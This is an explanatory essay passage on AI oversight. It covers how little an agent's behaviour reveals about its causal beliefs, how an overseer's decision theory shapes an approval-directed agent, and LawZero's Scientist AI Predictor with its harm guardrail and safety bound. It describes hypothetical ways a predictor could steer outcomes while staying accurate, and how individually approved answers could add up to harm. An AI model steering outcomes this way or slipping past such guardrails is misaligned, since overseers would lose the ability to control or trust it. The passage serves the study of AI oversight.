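Designers who can't read an agent's beliefs might try to infer them from its behaviour. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, work out how much an observer could learn this way and how well the observer could then predict what the agent would choose in an environment where it hasn't been tested.

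They assume that the agent acts as if it had a structural causal model of its surroundings and chose whatever has the highest expected utility under that model. They make no claim about how the agent works inside. They also assume that the agent is "grounded" in the environment where people have watched it, meaning that its model gives the right probabilities for the results of every decision it could make there. The model may still be wrong about what would happen elsewhere. The observer sees decisions, circumstances and results, but not the model. The observer in Richens and Everitt's earlier theorem has much more information, because they see how the agent responds to every local intervention and can recover its causal model from those responses.

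### A medical system and a second drug

In Bellot and colleagues' main example, an AI system chooses between two treatments, here called A and B. Patients come in five equally common types, which nobody can observe directly. Types 1 and 4 have blood pressure at level 1, and the others have it at level 0.

| Type | Blood pressure | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Level 1 | Fails | Works |
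| 2 | Level 0 | Fails | Works |
| 3 | Level 0 | Works | Fails |
| 4 | Level 1 | Works | Works |
| 5 | Level 0 | Fails | Fails |

A works for 40% of patients and B for 60%, so the system prescribes B. Now a hospital wants to use it for patients who also take a second drug, which sets everyone's blood pressure to level 1. Types 1 and 4 will respond as before, but nobody has seen how the other three types respond at that level.

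Bellot and colleagues construct two causal models that fit all the existing data. In one, the second drug changes the success rates to 20% for A and 80% for B, so a system with that model would keep prescribing B. In the other, it changes them to 80% for A and 40% for B, so the system would switch to A. An overseer who watches the system only with its original patients can't tell which model it has.

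The data do set some limits. Patients naturally at level 1 make up 40% of the population. B works for all of them and A for half, which gives B a lead of 20 percentage points across the whole population. The other 60% might all respond only to A or only to B, so the system could believe that B's overall advantage is anything from 20 − 60 = −40 points to 20 + 60 = 80 points. Since this range includes both positive and negative values, the observer can't rule out either treatment.

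In simple cases like this one, an observer can rule out a decision exactly when another decision's known lead exceeds the share of cases where the responses are unknown. If more than two-thirds of patients were naturally at level 1, with the same success rates among them, the observer could be sure that the system would keep prescribing B. Bellot and colleagues prove a general version of this condition. Whenever the condition fails, some model that fits the data would make the agent choose the other way.

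### When behaviour reveals little or nothing

Watching the system in several environments narrows the range, especially if somebody has already varied the things that will change. Weaker assumptions widen it. If the system's probabilities may differ from the true ones by up to 0.1 (in total variation distance, the largest gap for any event), the lower limit falls from −40 points to about −55. The system may also have learned a definition of health that differs from its designers' measure. If its definition counts a patient as healthy in at least 90% of the cases where the designers' measure does, the lower limit is −64. If nobody knows how the two are related, the data provide no lower limit.

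The observer also learns nothing if the agent knows that some part of its environment now works differently but nobody has specified how. Bellot and colleagues prove that the observer then can't rule out any decision, whatever the agent did before. Some knowledge of the new environment helps. For example, if a hospital knows that 90% of its older patients are at level 1, the system can't believe that B is more than about 55 points worse than A for those patients.

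Beliefs about fairness are even harder to infer. On one definition, a decision is fair to someone if its expected result would have been the same had they belonged to a different group. With utility measured from 0 to 1, the agent's belief about the difference could be anywhere in a range of width 1 that always includes zero. An observer can therefore never establish from behaviour alone that an agent believes its decisions are unfair, or that it believes they are close to fair. Behaviour partly constrains beliefs about harm. The success rates alone are consistent with the medical system believing that B harms none of the patients A would have helped, or that it harms 40% of the population.

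The bounds also depend on Bellot and colleagues' assumption that the agent ranks policies by the results of intervening. An observer who had seen an agent only in ordinary tasks couldn't tell whether it was this kind of agent or an evidential one, so predictions based on the bounds could fail if the new environment contained a copy of the agent or a predictor of its choices.

### Two decision theories in one system

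An overseer who doesn't know which decision theory an agent uses might hope to control it through the reward. Oesterheld (2019), in *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*, analyses an agent that chooses the action an overseer will score highest. The overseer tries to score each action by the utility it produces, but often has to estimate that utility.

The overseer and the agent therefore each make a calculation that needs a decision theory. If o is what the overseer has observed, the overseer can calculate the score R as E[U | a, o], as EDT would, or as E[U | do(a), o], as CDT would. The agent can then maximise either E[R | a] or E[R | do(a)].

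In a version of Newcomb's problem where the predictor is right 90% of the time, suppose the overseer sees how much money the agent ends up with. The score then depends only on the money, so the overseer's decision theory makes no difference. A CDT agent takes both boxes, while an EDT agent takes one because it expects $900,000 from one box and $101,000 from two.

Now suppose the money goes into an investment the overseer never sees, so the overseer can judge only the action. An EDT overseer awards 900,000 points for one box and 101,000 for two. Even a CDT agent will then take one box, because its action causes the score. A CDT overseer who thinks the closed box is equally likely to be full or empty awards 500,000 for one box and 501,000 for two, so even an EDT agent takes both.

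| What the overseer sees | CDT agent, EDT overseer | EDT agent, CDT overseer |
|---|---|---|
| The money | Two boxes | One box |
| Only the action | One box | Two boxes |

Once the agent has taken both boxes, the CDT overseer agrees that the closed one is probably empty and that $101,000 is the best estimate of what the agent got. But if her scores are accurate, the agent will take one box, which she considers a mistake. To get the agent to take both, she has to award 501,000 points for that choice, even though she expects it to have earned much less.

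Oesterheld concludes that designers who want the overseer's decision theory to determine the agent's choices should have the overseer assign the score before seeing any results. This makes the scores less accurate and may slow learning. If the overseer judges by both the action and the results, the designers have to make the overseer's and the agent's decision theories agree.

The analysis covers a single decision by an agent that already has a world model and knows how the overseer calculates scores. It leaves open which theory describes agents that are still learning, and the experiment on Kimi K2.6 suggests that a scoring rule can also change which theory a model favours. Applied to a trading system, the result means that a developer who rewards actual profits leaves Newcomb-like choices to the system's own decision theory, while one who has a grader approve each trade in advance leaves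 them to the grader. If the grader is another AI system, somebody has to examine its counterfactuals too.

### A predictor with no stake in the answer

LawZero, a nonprofit whose scientific director is Yoshua Bengio, wants to build an overseer that is indifferent to what happens. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out a formal case for this design, called Scientist AI. Its main component, the Predictor, takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. Training pushes the Predictor towards a Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that follow from a fixed prior and fixed data.

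The data record measurements, proofs and program outputs as facts, and nearly everything else as something somebody said. A flat-Earth web page is therefore evidence about its author, and the Predictor has to estimate separately whether the Earth is flat. Bengio and colleagues expect this to make the Predictor less likely to imitate the people who wrote the text, including their goals.

Training must also be consequence-invariant, meaning that nobody may reward, penalise or select a version of the Predictor because of what its answers would bring about. Trainers can still teach it to forecast the effects of its answers by asking what would happen if it gave a particular answer. If people later record an answer's effects, that record can enter the data for a future Predictor but can't affect the current one.

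Rewarding accuracy wouldn't be enough to prevent steering, as one of Bengio and colleagues' examples shows. A number goes up or down by one at each step. If the predictor announces a 60% chance that the number will go up, 60% becomes the true chance, as would any other value it announced between 25% and 75%. The predictor could therefore steer the number and still be accurate every time.

Bengio and colleagues therefore define consequence invariance as a symmetry. A predictor is consequence-invariant if its answers stay the same under every swap of possible futures that leaves the past and all the prior probabilities unchanged. In the example, one such swap exchanges up and down. A consequence-invariant predictor that gives a 70% chance of going up when the number is 5 must then give a 30% chance when it is −5. It can't steer the number to 10 from everywhere, because it would have to push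 upwards from both 5 and −5. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that it could still steer the number to 0, since that treats both sides alike. They require the training process to have the symmetry, though a half-trained Predictor may lack it, and they concede that the requirement is hard to verify from outside.

Sometimes more than one forecast would be accurate. In the earlier bank example, a forecast of a 10% chance of failure might prove right if people read it, and so might a forecast of 95%. In Scientist AI, a surrounding program called the scaffold chooses between such forecasts by explicit rules that people can audit, such as preferring the one with less predicted harm, so the designers decide in advance how the system will choose between the two futures.

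### Comparing an answer with silence

The scaffold also decides whether to release an answer at all. People first define a harmful event H. The scaffold then asks the Predictor how likely H is if it releases the answer q, and how likely H is if it releases nothing. It compares the log-odds, where the log-odds of a probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)):

increase = log-odds of H given do(release q) − log-odds of H given do(release nothing)

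If the increase reaches a threshold α, the scaffold withholds the answer. This check is the guardrail.

LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a user who asks whether certain steps would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor puts the chance at 55%, but it also estimates a 30% chance that revealing this would lead to harm, so the scaffold withholds the answer. The formula also requires the chance of harm if the user gets no answer. If that chance were 1%, answering would raise the log-odds of harm by about 3.7. If it were 29%, perhaps because the user could easily find out elsewhere, answering would raise them by only about 0.05, and the scaffold might release the answer.

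The comparison is a counterfactual because the scaffold either releases the answer or withholds it, so at least one of the two estimates concerns something that never happens. Both estimates come from the Predictor's own posterior. On harmless topics, people could check such estimates by withholding answers at random and comparing the results, but nobody should test the toxin question that way.

Treating silence as the cautious option is also a choice of baseline. Bengio and colleagues make this assumption, but it may be false if a doctor urgently needs to know whether an antidote is safe. They say that such situations need a separate analysis.

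The guardrail's intervention changes one answer and leaves the rule for all other questions unchanged. Suppose thousands of customers ask about their bank in slightly different ways, and discouraging answers would together cause a run on it. As long as the other customers get their answers, one more answer makes almost no difference, so the guardrail could let every answer through. Comparing a policy of answering with a policy of never answering would reveal the harm. Newcomb-like problems depend on the same distinction between changing one act and changing a policy.

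Bengio and colleagues measure the overall danger by comparing policies, and they acknowledge that individually acceptable answers might not be acceptable together. For example, if 100 answers each raised the log-odds of harm by 0.05 and the effects added up, a 1% chance of harm would become 60%. They therefore have to assume that the guardrail would keep the total risk low if the Predictor matched the posterior exactly.

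### The safety bound

The main theorem concerns the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor. A Predictor is dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of H, compared with never answering, by more than a limit the designers set.

The theorem groups possible Predictors into bands with similar training loss. Let R be the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, when the Predictor is random. Let C be the largest factor by which training multiplies that share within a band. Then at every step of training:

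P(the Predictor is dangerous) ≤ C × R

If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a million. The share of dangerous Predictors in each band can't exceed C × R, so the average over all bands can't either. Showing that C and R are small is harder than proving this bound.

For R, Bengio and colleagues argue that serious harm would require many coordinated errors. They imagine a mental-health chatbot that could damage 100 users only if the guardrail wrongly approved 100 critical messages to each of them. If 1% of Predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. But the errors might not be independent, since a Predictor that wrongly believed flattery to be harmless could make all 10,000 because of that belief. The theorem doesn't assume independence, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that dangerous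 Predictors may be less rare if the relevant errors hardly affect the training loss.

The argument for a small C is that consequence-invariant training contains no signal that favours dangerous Predictors. Training could still favour them by accident if danger correlated with something training rewards. Nobody can calculate C or R directly. Testers could refute the claim that R is small by finding many dangerous Predictors in one band, but finding none wouldn't prove it.

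The theorem uses the posterior's probabilities to measure harm, so even a very small bound would be relative to the posterior. If the data don't reveal a hazard, a Predictor could match the posterior perfectly, count as safe and still release a dangerous answer. If several causal models fit the data equally well, their weights depend on the prior, as with the two models of the second drug. Two Predictors faithful to different priors could therefore differ on whether an answer was harmful.

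### Stated limits and outside criticism

Bengio and colleagues exclude several risks from their guarantee: deliberate misuse, honest mistakes, agents built on top of the Predictor, and interactions between several Predictors. They specify what sorting the data into facts and claims must achieve but don't yet give an algorithm for it. Their accuracy results assume that data and computing power keep growing. The guardrail relies on accurately evaluating what would happen if the system gave a particular answer. *The Scientist AI*, an earlier overview by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026), describes this as an open problem.

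The guarantee also requires training a Predictor from scratch. LawZero is fine-tuning existing models as well, which is quicker but loses the mathematical guarantees, according to the summary of the interview *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence* (80,000 Hours, 2026).

Some critics doubt that a system that never acts could learn what causes what, and the causal hierarchy theorem supports this doubt in general. But the Predictor's data would include reports of experiments, and others have replied that time order and the causal language people use provide further assumptions. The objection shows that the Predictor's counterfactuals depend on such assumptions, but not that it can't have counterfactuals.

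Another objection is that answers can be dangerous even if the system has no goals. If asked how to cure cancer, the system might describe a plan that includes building an unsafe agent. The guardrail should catch this, but only if the Predictor forecasts the harm.

Critics also expect Scientist AI to arrive too late, or to lose out to systems that can act. Bengio answers in the interview that the Predictor can become an agent if people ask it how likely an action is to achieve a goal while remaining safe. In Oesterheld's terms, the Predictor would be an overseer that judges actions before seeing their results, so the form of the question would determine the decision theory. Asking for P(goal | a) would produce an EDT agent, and P(goal | do(a)) a CDT agent. In a dilemma against a copy, somebody would also have to specify whether do(a) changes the copy's action.

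### What a developer would have to record and test

If counterfactual structure is partly a design choice, tests of an agent's skill won't reveal all of it. Developers would have to write some of their choices down and design tests for them:

| Choice | What to record | A possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | What people varied while watching the agent, and what may change in use | Vary those things in simulation and compare the agent's decisions |
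| Scoring | Whether the overseer sees results or only actions, and whether it conditions or intervenes | Set the same Newcomb-like problem with the results visible to the overseer and then hidden |
| Intervention | Whether a comparison changes one answer or the rule for all of them | Estimate the harm both ways and look for disagreements |
| Baseline | What happens when the system withholds an answer, and how long afterwards harm counts | Withhold low-risk answers at random and check the predicted difference |
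| Prior | Which causal assumptions the data can't check | Repeat the harm estimates with other priors that fit the data |

Developers would have to repeat the tests after further training, because that training can change how a system reasons about its choices. They would also need to state which beliefs no behavioural test can reveal, such as an agent's view of whether its decisions are fair.

If a harm estimate changes greatly with the prior, the developer has to choose which prior to trust as well as set the guardrail's threshold. A cautious developer could have the guardrail withhold an answer whenever the estimated harm is too high under at least one reasonable prior, though this could make the system much less useful. In the case of the second drug, the hospital could instead leave prescribing to doctors until a trial has compared both treatments in patients who take that drug.
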